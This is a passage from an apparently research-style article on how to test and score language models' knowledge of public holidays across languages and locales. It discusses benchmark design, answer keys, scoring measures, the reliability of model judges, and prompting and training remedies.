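Guessing a person's religion from their language is riskier still. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, argues against treating Arabic speakers as one culture and points to the large Christian minorities in Egypt and Lebanon. Keleg cites a test of Arabic models that marks as true the statement that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their identity, and suggests writing "most Arabs" instead. A model that scored well on the original wording could, in effect, learn to overlook Arab Christians.

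Suppose a Copt in Cairo asks in Arabic which holidays fall around the new year. A model that treats Arabic as a sign that the user is Muslim might leave out Christmas. One that treats the user as Christian and gives 25 December would be right for a Maronite Catholic in Beirut but wrong for the Copt.

To list public holidays, a model needs only the user's country, not their faith. Lebanon's official holidays include both Eids, Christmas, and the Catholic and Orthodox dates of Good Friday, so a complete list would serve Muslims and Christians alike. When to fast or go to church does depend on faith, which a model can't infer from the fact that someone writes in Arabic. Miao and colleagues raise a similar concern about people with two cultures, whom a model could easily treat as having only one. American Independence Day is still a poor default in Arabic, since few Arabic speakers of any religion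 live where it is a holiday.

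## Building a holiday test set

Researchers have published several large tests of what language models know about different cultures, but holidays are only a small part of them. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives Korean or Bengali speakers a foreign festival or the wrong date has to build a new test.

### What existing tests cover

BLEnD and CulturalBench are two of the best-known tests of everyday cultural knowledge. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews both and proposes a different design. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies short texts that models write about daily life. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets practical problems, such as choosing flowers for a Chinese festival. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) turns multiple-choice questions from a quiz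 website into a test called TriviaRoomQA.

| Test | Size | Coverage | Holiday content | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Over 52,000 question–answer pairs | 13 languages, 16 countries | Shares a category with leisure | Low for cultures with little text online |
| CulturalBench | 1,696 questions | 45 countries and regions, in English | Mixed with other everyday subjects | 28.7% to 61.5%, all subjects |
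| MAKIEval | 500 texts per model for each language, country and topic | 13 languages, 19 countries and regions | None | None for holidays |
| CulturALL | 2,610 questions | 14 languages, 51 countries and regions | Split between "Heritage" and "Belief" | Up to 44.5%, all subjects |
| TriviaRoomQA | 8,640 questions in French, 3,300 of them also in five other languages | Six European languages | 90 questions on "Celebrations" | 56% for celebrations |

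Only TriviaRoomQA has a score for holidays alone, and its 90 holiday questions are all about Christmas, Halloween and Saint Nicholas Day. Thirty models averaged 56% on them in French, compared with 53% on all the French questions and 25% for random guessing. The margin of error puts the holiday score between 50% and 62%, so holidays were not clearly easier or harder than other subjects. All the models had downloadable weights, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots. It also doesn't cover Eid, Diwali or Tết.

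CulturALL is more relevant, as it includes questions on the dates of new year celebrations and what people may eat during religious holidays. But Lin and colleagues give no scores by subject, so readers can't separate the holiday results from the rest. They also removed every question that all 15 of their model set-ups answered correctly. Branco and colleagues likewise asked their writers to prefer questions that ChatGPT got wrong. Hard questions are useful for ranking models, but a test meant to measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers should keep the easy ones.

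Some national tests cover celebrations as a separate subject. One of them, SaudiCulture, has 441 questions about Saudi Arabia. GPT-4 scored over 50% in all but one section, according to Branco and colleagues. But a test of one country can't show whether a model confuses that country with its neighbours.

### Choose locales, not languages

*Dia dos Namorados* (lovers' day) is on 14 February in Portugal and 12 June in Brazil, so a test with a single answer for Portuguese would mark a correct date wrong. Testing the two countries separately can show whether a model gives the Brazilian date for both.

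Pairs of locales that share a language but celebrate the same holiday on different dates are therefore a good place to start. Besides Portugal and Brazil, they include Bangladesh and West Bengal for Bengali New Year, and Russia and Ukraine for Christmas. Branco and colleagues similarly asked for questions whose answers differ between Portugal and other Portuguese-speaking countries.

Country labels can also hide differences between groups, as Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *CultureConverse*. They simulated conversations with users from ten parts of East and Southeast Asia, divided into 58 groups such as Malaysian Chinese who follow Taoism and Buddhism. They sampled every group equally so that the small ones had enough conversations for a separate result. A holiday test could do the same for Copts and Muslims in Egypt, but only on questions where the group changes the answer.

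The choice of locales shouldn't depend on how well models perform there. Zhao and colleagues dropped Hausa and Yoruba, two West African languages, because some models often wrote text unrelated to the request. That made sense for a study of cultural detail, but a holiday test that did the same would leave out some of the people chatbots serve worst.

### Build the answer key

An answer key needs a source for each kind of holiday. Government lists are the authority on public holidays, including substitute days off when a holiday falls on a weekend. In 2027, for example, Japan's Vernal Equinox Day falls on Sunday 21 March, so the following Monday is also a day off. Religious authorities decide when a faith observes its festivals. Popular customs such as White Day may appear in neither source, so people from the locale have to add them.

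If a government and a religious authority give different dates, as they can for Eid, the key should keep both and label them.

Calendar software can supply the dates of movable holidays for years ahead if it uses the right calendar. ICU, a programming library in many phones and computers, has separate Chinese and Korean lunisolar calendars. The Chinese one would put Seollal a day early in 2027. Vietnam's calendar can also differ from China's, as in 2007, when Tết fell on 17 February and Chinese New Year on the 18th.

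Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as their answer key. It covers thousands of festivals and gives their names in many languages, so it is a good place to find candidates, but it is a weaker authority on what is correct. Anyone can edit an article, and an article may not reflect a change in the law like Ukraine's in 2023. An article may also describe a festival at length without making clear whether the festival is a day off in a particular country. Most language models were trained on Wikipedia too, so the same mistake could appear in both the key and the model's answer, and the test would count it as correct.

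The researchers also made an error when matching countries to languages. They assigned Thanksgiving to English-speaking culture because, they wrote, the official languages of the countries that celebrate it "are all English". But one of those countries is Canada, where French is also an official language, so by their own rule Thanksgiving should have counted as a correct answer in French. An answer key organised by locale avoids this problem by listing Thanksgiving for French speakers in Canada but not for those in France.

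Zhao and colleagues used Wikidata for names. This database, linked to Wikipedia, gives each thing one identifying number and lists its names in many languages. A holiday test could use it to recognise *Kurban Bayramı* and *Idul Adha* as the same feast. The matches need checking because one word can have several entries. "Lemon", for example, can be a fruit or a film, so they followed each entry's categories to find the right one. "Independence Day" is similarly ambiguous because it is a film and a holiday in dozens of countries.

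### Choose the question types

Four types of question cover most of the errors that people meet.

| Type | Example without a country | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Open list | Which days are public holidays in 2027? | Substitution and omission |
| Date of a named festival | When is Independence Day? | A foreign or outdated date |
| Festival on a named date | Which holiday is on 15 August? | Another country's holiday |
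| Whether a country observes a day | Is Thanksgiving a public holiday? | Treating a foreign holiday as local |

The open list question should not ask for a fixed number of holidays, because a model may then have to leave out correct answers. The question about 15 August is useful in several languages because Italy, South Korea and India each have a different public holiday that day. The yes/no questions need equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, which those in *SPAN* do not have.

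Each question should have an explicit form that names the country and an implicit form that leaves it out. A test with only explicit questions can miss a model's failure to assume the right culture. Branco and colleagues collected 327 questions in Portuguese that fit Portugal without naming it, such as "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% correctly, but 78% when instructed to assume Portuguese culture. They also adapted 232 questions from BLEnD, most of which name the country, and on these the same instruction made almost no difference (55% correct both times).

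The implicit questions also separated similar models more clearly. Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama with extra training in Portuguese, beat the original by 14 percentage points on the implicit questions but by only 2 on the adapted BLEnD ones. These gaps are probably larger than ordinary questions would produce, because the writers looked for questions that chatbots get wrong.

The two forms should differ only in the name of the country. Veselovsky and colleagues also changed the language, which can affect scores a lot. When Lin and colleagues translated their questions into English, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 44.5% to 36.4%, perhaps because the original language had been a clue to the country.

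A festival's name can also reveal the country. "When is Seollal?" points to Korea in any language, so implicit questions about dates work best for days with general names, such as Mother's Day. Zhao and colleagues hinted at the country with a typical first name, such as Juan for Spain. That would work poorly for holidays, because Juan could also be Mexican and a model might guess the user's religion from other names.

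### Have native speakers write the questions

Translating a prompt can change its meaning. The prompts in the study by Wang and colleagues are all supposed to ask for ten public holidays, but they use terms with different meanings.

| Language | Term in the prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 公共节日 | Public festivals |
| Japanese | 公众假日 | Public holidays, but in Chinese |
| Korean | *gonghyuil* | Public holidays |
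| Indonesian | *hari libur nasional* | National days off |
| Arabic | *aʿyād rasmiyya* | Official feasts |
| Italian | *giorni festivi* | Holidays, a term that can include Sundays |

The Japanese prompt uses a Chinese term where a Japanese speaker would normally write 祝日 (*shukujitsu*). The term includes 众, a simplified character that standard Japanese does not use. The Indonesian prompt ends with "says", apparently a typo for *saya* ("me"), though the error may exist only in the printed paper.

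The Chinese term matters more. China's official lists instead use *fǎdìng jiéjiàrì* (statutory holidays), and "public festivals" could reasonably include Valentine's Day. ChatGPT may have lost some points in Chinese because of the wording.

But wording can't explain most of the results. The older text-davinci-003 scored well in both Chinese and Japanese, although the paper gives only one prompt per language. The Indonesian prompt is clearly about national days off, and GPT-4 still answered with American holidays. The faults mainly weaken comparisons between languages. For example, ChatGPT may have scored lower in Japanese than in Indonesian partly because of differences in how well the prompts were worded.

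A fluently translated question can still be about a festival that the target country doesn't celebrate. BLEnD collected questions from native speakers, translated them and replaced the name of the country. Branco and colleagues found that one of the resulting questions asks, in Chinese, for the main Thanksgiving dish in China. A test could keep that question if its answer key accepted "Thanksgiving is not a Chinese holiday", but a key that expected a dish would reward a model for inventing a custom.

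Native speakers can avoid such faults if they also know the country. *Autocarro* and *ônibus* both mean "bus" in Portuguese, but the first is used in Portugal and the second in Brazil. A Brazilian who wrote questions for Portugal could easily hint at the wrong country. For Spanish, Zhao and colleagues had people from both Spain and Latin America check the prompts. Lin and colleagues relied mostly on native speakers, but their volunteers for Korean, Japanese, Spanish and English were Chinese people who had studied those languages for eight to twenty years.

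Review catches many of the remaining problems. Reviewers of CulturALL's draft questions accepted 75% unchanged, revised 8% and rejected 17%. For a holiday test, one person from the locale could write each question and another could answer it without seeing the answer key. If their answers differ, the question is probably ambiguous or the key is incomplete.

### Generate the dates by code

The answer key should contain a rule for each holiday, such as "fifteenth day of the eighth Chinese month", and a program should turn the rule into a date for the chosen year, because a fixed date soon becomes outdated. One example in CulturALL depends on recognising a late-August festival in China, presumably Qixi. Qixi fell on 29 August in 2025 but falls on 8 August in 2027, so the question will mislead models unless it states the year.

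A new year also makes memorised answers less useful. Developers train models on text from the web, which may include published tests and their answers. Branco and colleagues therefore keep their questions offline and share them on request, which makes the test harder for outsiders to check. To stop answers from going out of date, they allow only questions that people could answer from information at least three years old. A holiday test can't follow that rule, because people want to know when a festival falls this year or next.

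Generated questions, like those in *SPAN*, can cover any year. Many websites list holidays for 2027, so a model may reproduce those dates from its training data. A year such as 2041 is a better test of whether it can calculate holiday dates.

Code can't predict a new law or a sighting of the moon, so someone has to check the government lists shortly before each test. For Eid al-Fitr in 2027, the answer key can give only a forecast, which is 9 or 10 March in most countries. Once the authorities in a locale announce the date, it should replace the forecast for that locale.

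### Repeat each question and record the conditions

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, the 95% margin of error after *n* repeats is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that is right half the time, the margin is ±31 percentage points after ten repeats. A hundred repeats reduce it to 10 points, and the 500 that Zhao and colleagues used reduce it to about 4.

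Repeating a question more times makes its result more precise but gives no information about other festivals. If a test is limited to 500 answers, asking fifty questions ten times each would usually be more useful than asking one question 500 times.

Test conditions can change the result as much as the choice of model. Mosolova and Seddah ran their questions with and without the hidden formatting that chatbots use to separate the user's words from the model's. On the French version of the shared questions, the formatting raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 66% to 75% but lowered that of Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, from 67% to 57%. Results from a programming interface may therefore not match what people see in an app, so testers should record which one they used.

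Web search can make an even bigger difference. It raised the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 47% to 79% on the French quiz questions. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.9% to 44.5% but did little for two Qwen models. Gemini also did better with no fixed limit on its reasoning (44.5%) than with a limit of 128 tokens (39.3%). Testers should therefore record the search and reasoning settings, the exact model version and the date.

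Location matters most for implicit questions. A chatbot may have access to a user's rough location through the IP address or account settings, so the same question in Indonesian may get a different answer when sent from a server in Virginia than when typed in Jakarta. Testers should use a new account with no saved memories and record the location their questions appear to come from.

### A worked example: the lunar new year in 2027

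The lunar new year of 2027 is a good test because Korea's Seollal falls a day later than the Chinese and Vietnamese festivals. In 2026 all three fell on 17 February, so a test for that year would not have caught a model that used the Chinese calendar for Korea.

| | Chinese in mainland China | Korean in South Korea | Vietnamese in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted names | 春节 (*Chūnjié*, Spring Festival), 农历新年 (lunar new year) | 설날 (*Seollal*), 설 (*Seol*) | *Tết Nguyên Đán*, *Tết* |
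| First day of the new year | Saturday 6 February | Sunday 7 February | Saturday 6 February |
| Legal days off | 5–8 February, plus any days swapped with weekends | 6–9 February | Five days, which the government schedules each year |

Native speakers would write the questions in each language. In English they would look like this:

| Question | China | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days are public holidays in 2027? | Full list, including Spring Festival | Full list, including Seollal | Full list, including Tết |
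| When is the first day of the lunar new year in 2027? | 6 February | 7 February | 6 February |
| Which festival is on 7 February 2027? | Second day of Spring Festival | Seollal itself | Second day of Tết |
| Is the first day of the lunar new year a public holiday? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Halloween a public holiday? | No | No | No |

The explicit version of each question adds "in China", "in South Korea" or "in Vietnam". Five questions, each in two forms and three locales, make 30 prompts, and repeating each prompt ten times gives 300 answers per model. A model that used China's date everywhere would be right about the first day in China and Vietnam, so only the Korean questions would reveal the error.

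The hardest item to prepare in Chinese is the question that asks for a list of public holidays without naming a country. It is written in simplified characters, so the user is unlikely to be in Taiwan or Hong Kong, but could be in Singapore or Malaysia rather than mainland China. The lunar new year falls on 6 February in all three countries, but their other public holidays differ, so the answer key needs a separate list for each.

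## Scoring the answers

Whoever scores the answers has to decide whether "05/05" is a correct date for the Dragon Boat Festival and whether Valentine's Day belongs on a list of Chinese holidays. Wang and colleagues turned such decisions into a single number, which is easy to calculate but leaves out much of what a person planning a week off would want to know.

### The In-Culture Score

The In-Culture Score is the number of items, out of ten listed, that belong to the culture of the language of the question. Wang and colleagues gave points by two rules:

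- An item belongs to the cultures that celebrate it according to Wikipedia. Thanksgiving therefore earned a point in English but none in Chinese.
- An item that several cultures share, such as New Year's Day, earns a point in each of their languages.

ChatGPT's Chinese list from 2023 scored 3, which fits New Year's Day, Women's Day and Lunar New Year.

Neither rule mentions dates. According to a caption in the paper, an item is wrong if either its name or its date is wrong, but the researchers don't seem to have applied this consistently. In Korean, text-davinci-003 gave wrong dates for White Day, Constitution Day and Seollal but lost only two points.

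### Recall, foreign items and dates

Comparing the list with China's public holidays shows what a score of 3 leaves out. China has seven: New Year's Day, Spring Festival (Lunar New Year), Qingming (Tomb-Sweeping Day), Labour Day, Dragon Boat Festival, Mid-Autumn Festival and National Day. Nanjing Municipal People's Government's *Public holidays for 2024* (2024) lists Women's Day separately, among days for part of the population. According to Xinhua's *China extends public holidays by two days* (2024), a later State Council decree lengthened Spring Festival and Labour Day by a day each from 2025. The decree added no new festival, so the same seven names work as an answer key for 2023 and for 2026.

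Three measures cover most of what the In-Culture Score misses:

- Local recall = holidays in the answer key that the answer names ÷ all holidays in the answer key
- Foreign share = foreign items in the answer ÷ all items in the answer
- Date accuracy = correct dates ÷ all dates given for holidays in the answer key

An item counts as foreign if it is neither a public holiday nor a common custom in the locale. The table applies the measures to three Chinese lists from the 2023 study. ChatGPT wrote two of them, one in answer to the plain question and one in answer to a version that mentioned Chinese culture.

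| | ChatGPT, plain question | ChatGPT, Chinese culture named | text-davinci-003, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Culture Score | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Local recall | 2 of 7 (29%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Public holidays on the list | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Local customs without a general day off | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foreign items | 5 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Correct dates for public holidays | 1 of 1 | No dates given | 3 of 5 |

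The 10 in the middle column is worked out from the two rules, because the paper gives only an average for questions that name a culture. All ten items on that list are Chinese or shared with China, but Labour Day is missing. Four of the ten (Lantern Festival, Qixi, Double Ninth Festival and Winter Solstice) are not public holidays in mainland China, although the researchers meant to ask for public holidays.

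By these measures, text-davinci-003 did as well as ChatGPT with the culture named, though it left out New Year's Day, while ChatGPT left out Labour Day. Its In-Culture Score is two points lower, probably because it listed Valentine's Day and a "Senior Citizens' Day" on 24 August. China's day for older people is the Double Ninth Festival, in autumn.

The foreign share depends on which customs count as local. The table counts Valentine's Day and Christmas as local because many people in Chinese cities now celebrate them. A stricter rule based on origin would raise the foreign share of ChatGPT's plain list from 50% to 70%. Either rule is defensible, but the same one has to apply to every model.

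Date accuracy covers only holidays in the answer key, because counting every date would give ChatGPT's plain list a perfect score even though the list is of little use in China. All nine of its dates are right, including those for St Patrick's Day and American Independence Day.

All these figures also depend on the locale. In Hong Kong, Double Ninth is a statutory holiday, and employers choose between Winter Solstice and Christmas for another, according to the Hong Kong Labour Department's *增加法定假日* ("More Statutory Holidays"). If the several days of Lunar New Year count as one holiday, Hong Kong had twelve statutory holidays in 2024. The list that names Chinese culture contains eight of them, so its number of public holidays rises from six to eight, but its recall falls from 86% to 67%. In Taiwan, the name "National Day" would still match but the date of 1 October would not, because the Directorate-General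 of Personnel Administration's *2024 Government Agencies Workday Overview* (2024) gives 10 October.

### Why one number is not enough

Each measure is easy to satisfy on its own. A chatbot could reach 100% recall by listing every holiday in the world. If it named only New Year's Day, it would have no foreign items and perfect date accuracy, but a recall of one in seven.

The F1 score is a common way to combine precision and recall. It is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in the list and the key. ChatGPT's plain list scores 4 ÷ 17, or 0.24, and the list with the culture named scores 12 ÷ 17, or 0.71. This ranking is sensible, but F1 doesn't distinguish a harmless local extra from an American import. If Thanksgiving replaced Qixi on the better list, the score would stay at 0.71, because neither is a public holiday in China.

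The In-Culture Score has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes answers from other cultures but not missing answers. In Japanese, text-davinci-003 got a perfect score even though its recall was only 63%.

Averages can also hide what a developer needs to fix in each model. In Altinisik and colleagues' study of Arabic answers, Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness and Fanar 2.0 averaged 3.83, but Gemini lost marks mostly for its framing, while Fanar lost them mostly for errors about scripture.

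### Marking rules for hard cases

The rules below are suggestions, not an established standard. What matters most is to write them down before anyone sees the answers.

| Case | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several accepted names | Accept any name in the key, but count the festival once | Tabaski and Eid al-Adha in Senegal |
| Another country's name for the festival | Mark the name wrong and the date separately | "Chinese New Year" for Seollal |
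| Feast that depends on seeing the moon | Allow a day either way until the authorities announce the date | Eid al-Fitr in 2027 |
| Movable feast without a year | Compare with the year in the question or, if it has none, the current year | Easter on "21 April" |
| Date without a calendar | Mark as ambiguous | Dragon Boat Festival on "05/05" |
| Custom without a day off | Record as a local custom, neither a match nor foreign | Qixi on a list of public holidays |
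| Disputed day | Mark the official facts as usual and the description separately | Australia Day |

Allowing a one-day error for moon-sighted feasts can let wrong answers pass. In 2026, when India celebrated Eid al-Fitr a day after Saudi Arabia, a model that gave everyone the Saudi date would have passed in both countries. Once the local date has been announced, the marker should require it. The marker should go by the date of the answer rather than the date of marking, because the result of a sighting can't be known in advance. Calculated feasts such as Easter and Lunar New Year need no tolerance.

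Ambiguous dates deserve their own category because the fault is easy to fix. "The fifth day of the fifth lunar month" would get full marks unless the question asked for a Gregorian date. Counting the ambiguous "05/05" as correct would raise text-davinci-003's date accuracy in Chinese from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5.

Answers can also receive partial credit. Madhusudan and colleagues gave half a point to partly correct answers, and also tried 0.3 and 0.7. The eight models' scores stayed within three or four percentage points of one another at all three values, which suggests that the choice of weight matters little. But half a point can mean either that an answer left something out or that it added too much. For holidays it is better to record these errors separately, because they have different remedies.

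Answers about disputed holidays are the hardest to score. Altinisik and colleagues had three native Arabic speakers rate each answer from 1 to 5 and explain the rating in writing. If three people give 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all three had given a 3. The researchers argue that a single correct label would settle such disagreements arbitrarily. Test designers can instead publish the spread of the ratings and the reasons for them, and exclude questions from the accuracy score when people from the locale disagree about the correct answer.

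### How serious is the mistake?

None of the measures so far distinguishes an odd name from an invented religious saying. The five-level scale below is an untested proposal.

| Level | What the mistake does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slip | The reader understands the answer anyway | "Christmas Day" for 26 December in German |
| 2. Unhelpful | The answer includes something irrelevant or leaves out a minor day | Canada Day on an Italian list |
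| 3. Misleading | The reader could make the wrong plans | Seollal at the end of December |
| 4. Misrepresentation | The answer gives a community a custom or belief that is not its own | An egg hunt at Eid |
| 5. Religious offence | The answer falsifies scripture or tells believers to break a rule of their faith | An invented saying of the Prophet about a festival |

When a mistake fits several levels, the highest should count. For instance, a wrong date for the start of a fast can disrupt religious observance as well as planning. Some people would reorder the scale, because a missed flight can do more damage than a false story about eggs. A test could avoid that argument by recording practical harm and offence separately, though this would mean more work for the markers.

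The levels are ranks, so averaging them makes little sense. Nine slips at level 1 and one invented saying at level 5 average 1.4, which looks nearly harmless. Counting the mistakes at each level and printing every level 4 and 5 answer in full is more useful.

People in different countries will also place the same mistake at different levels. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, showed five people in each of 12 countries short invented scenes and asked whether the AI system in them had behaved badly, for example by stereotyping someone. The scenes covered 11 questions of interpretation. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one question, and on four questions some countries gave opposite answers. Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about stereotypes. The scenes were not about holidays, but the results are a good reason to have people from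 the locale set the level.

### People or models as markers

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers now use a language model as a judge. In *SPAN*, GPT-4o agreed with people on 1,232 of 1,260 answers, but this was about the easiest kind of marking because the judge was given the correct date.

Percentages like this can flatter a judge. If nearly all the answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything will agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

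κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall kappa between GPT-4o's scores and people's scores was 0.95. For answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got few dates right, GPT-4o's scores matched people's on 204 of 210, but the kappa was only 0.87.

Judges do worse when a question has more than one valid answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many communities, the judges rejected about 5% of plainly correct answers but 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. A judge like that might well reject "Tabaski" if the key had only "Eid al-Adha", so the key should list every accepted name. Adding a second judge would catch only some of these errors, because the two judges shared about two-thirds of their mistakes.

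### Judging what is appropriate

People and models both find it harder to judge whether a custom is misplaced or a description is offensive than whether a date is correct. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), human annotators agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer was factually wrong, but only 72% of the time on whether one was culturally appropriate. The Arabic speakers in the study by Altinisik and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.54, a measure of agreement that penalises small differences less than large ones. When people disagree this much, no judge can agree closely with all of them.

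Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini as a judge by comparing its ratings of simulated conversations with those of 42 people from East and Southeast Asia. On a five-point scale, the model came within one point of the people's consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The higher figure doesn't make the model a better judge than a person, because agreeing with the consensus of three people is easier than agreeing with any one of them. A one-point margin is also generous on a five-point scale. The researchers don't consider the judge a replacement for experts on what is true of a culture.

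In a stricter comparison, human markers agreed with each other more often than with an AI judge. Madhusudan and colleagues checked 200 answers about regional customs in India. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with each of two human markers 87–88% of the time, while the markers agreed with each other 97% of the time. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to decide whether answers from two regions described the same practice, as one would when matching Lohri to Pongal, and people overruled it in 28.9% of cases.

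Agreement also varies by community. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to rate illustrated AI stories about living with diabetes on a scale from 0 to 100. Five model judges, including GPT-5.5, rated the same stories.

| Community | How the model judges compared with people |
|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | Strong correlation, 0.82 to 0.89 |
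| Hausa (Nigeria) | Fairly strong correlation, 0.67 to 0.80 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | No statistically reliable correlation |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | Scores 35 to 45 points too high |

A single figure for "agreement with humans" would have hidden the results in the last two rows. The researchers ran each judge three times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently scores answers 40 points too high.

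Kappas in *CulturalRiddles* vary similarly, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. In *CuBEs*, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the local majority. Judges agreed most with people in countries where people agreed most with one another.

Model judges can mark too generously or too strictly, so no single correction works for all of them. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human marker on 1,238 answers. On one of the four criteria, the human's average mark was 0.05 and the model's was 0.57, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.11. On another criterion, kappa was 0.83. In *DIWALI* (2025), two small models used as judges also gave higher marks than five human raters. In *The Culture Within* (2026), by contrast, two judges agreed with people about 86% of the time on whether an answer fitted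 a documented social norm, and were stricter than people in most of the disagreements.

*CURE* (2025) reports large disagreements between a judge and people on 78 of 400 answers. Of these, 38% arose from distinctions between subgroups, 32% from conflicts between norms, and 24% from the judge mistaking length for logic. The first two problems could often arise in answers about holidays, for example with Copts and Catholics in Cairo, or with a day that some people celebrate and others mourn.

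For a holiday test, it makes sense to have a program check the dates, which need no judgement, and a model match the names against a list of accepted ones. People from the locale should mark customs, descriptions and anything that might be at level 4 or 5. They should also re-mark a sample of the model's decisions in every locale. With 200 re-marked answers, an agreement rate of 87% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If those 200 are split equally across ten locales, the margin for each locale is about 15 points, which is too wide to identify a language in which the model marks poorly.

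### What repeated lists add

One list of ten items is very little evidence. With seven holidays in the Chinese key, naming one more raises recall by 14 points.

In the three repeats by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's score stayed the same in Chinese and Japanese, but in Indonesian it was 2, 3 and 4. The paper's table gives a standard deviation of 0 for Indonesian and 0.6 for Japanese. The scores give 1 for Indonesian and 0 for Japanese, so the table's figures seem to have shifted by one column.

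Different lists can get the same score. A model could replace Women's Day with Labour Day and still score 3, although its recall would rise from two holidays to three. Testers should therefore record the share of runs that include each holiday in the key.

An omission is stronger evidence when it repeats across more runs. If a model leaves out the Dragon Boat Festival in all of *n* runs, its true inclusion rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the usual 95% confidence level.

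| Runs without the festival | Highest plausible rate of inclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

A single list is hardly enough to tell whether the model usually leaves the festival out, but if ten lists omit it, it is fairly safe to say that most users who ask this question will not see it.

Testers should calculate recall for each run and then average the results, rather than pool the runs into one list. Ten runs could together mention all seven Chinese holidays even if no single answer included more than three, and a user normally sees only one answer.

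## What reduces the errors

A remedy for one kind of holiday error may not fix another. Naming the user's country can keep Thanksgiving off a list for Indonesians, but it doesn't help a model calculate the date of Eid. Calendar software can calculate that date but can't determine which country the user means.

### Naming the culture

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of getting ChatGPT to take culture into account. They put "In the culture of [lang]" before the question, replacing [lang] with the name of the language. They also tried asking ChatGPT to "consider the culture associated with the query language", without naming it.

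| Wording | Average In-Culture Score in English | Average in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| "In the culture of [lang]" | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| "Consider the culture associated with the query language" | 2.0 | 1.1 |

These averages are for the ChatGPT of 2023 and cover all eight topics. The paper gives no separate holiday scores for the reworded questions, but the holiday lists must have scored well too, because 9.9 is so close to the maximum. There were 72 lists (eight topics in nine languages), and for their average to round to 9.9, they can have lost at most ten points in total. Even if all ten came from holiday lists, the holiday average would still be 8.9, compared with 3.9 for the plain question.

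The vaguer wording failed because ChatGPT didn't connect it with the user's language. According to Wang and colleagues, it always replied that as an AI language model it had no specific culture. The phrase "query language" may have added to the confusion, since it normally means a computer language for searching databases. ChatGPT's Chinese list with this wording included Easter, Mother's Day, Father's Day and Thanksgiving. Compared with its list for the plain question, it added Labour Day but dropped Lunar New Year, so it still named only two of China's seven public holidays.

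Naming a language is less precise than naming a country. A list "in the culture of Arabic" could mix Moroccan and Saudi holidays and still score 10, although it wouldn't be useful for planning a year in either country. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that even naming the country doesn't remove every American answer.

A prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), a study of models for Indian languages, reports that changing the prompt did not help these models answer questions about Indian culture. Explicit prompts can also make longer answers more stereotyped.

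Steering a model's internal activity avoids some of that stereotyping but improves accuracy less than naming the country does. In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, steering added 3 percentage points on questions about everyday culture, compared with 11 for naming the country. Users of commercial chatbots also can't use steering, because they don't have access to the model's internal numbers.

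### Training on more local text

Developers could instead change what a model learns. ERNIE, which Baidu trained on similar amounts of Chinese and English text, far outscored GPT-4 in Chinese (7.6 against 1.8) but did somewhat worse in English (6.0 against 7.5). (The paper's scores for individual topics give GPT-4 an average of 1.5 in Chinese, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the comparison.)

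The two models came from different companies and differed in more than their training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that text. The older text-davinci-003 gives further reason for doubt, because it averaged 7.0 in Chinese, almost as high as ERNIE, although OpenAI had trained it mainly on English text. A model evidently didn't need equal amounts of Chinese and English text to list Chinese festivals.

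A better test is to compare one model before and after extra training. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) did this with four small models, two of them designed for Arabic (ALLaM and Fanar). The researchers trained each model on about 1,000 examples at a time and tested it on 180 questions about the culture of six Arab countries. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

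| Extra training | ALLaM | Fanar | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm (culture of 22 Arab countries) | −3.7 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
| ArabCulture (culture of 13 Arab countries) | −0.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −2.8 |
| Arabic language and grammar | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.5 | +2.6 |

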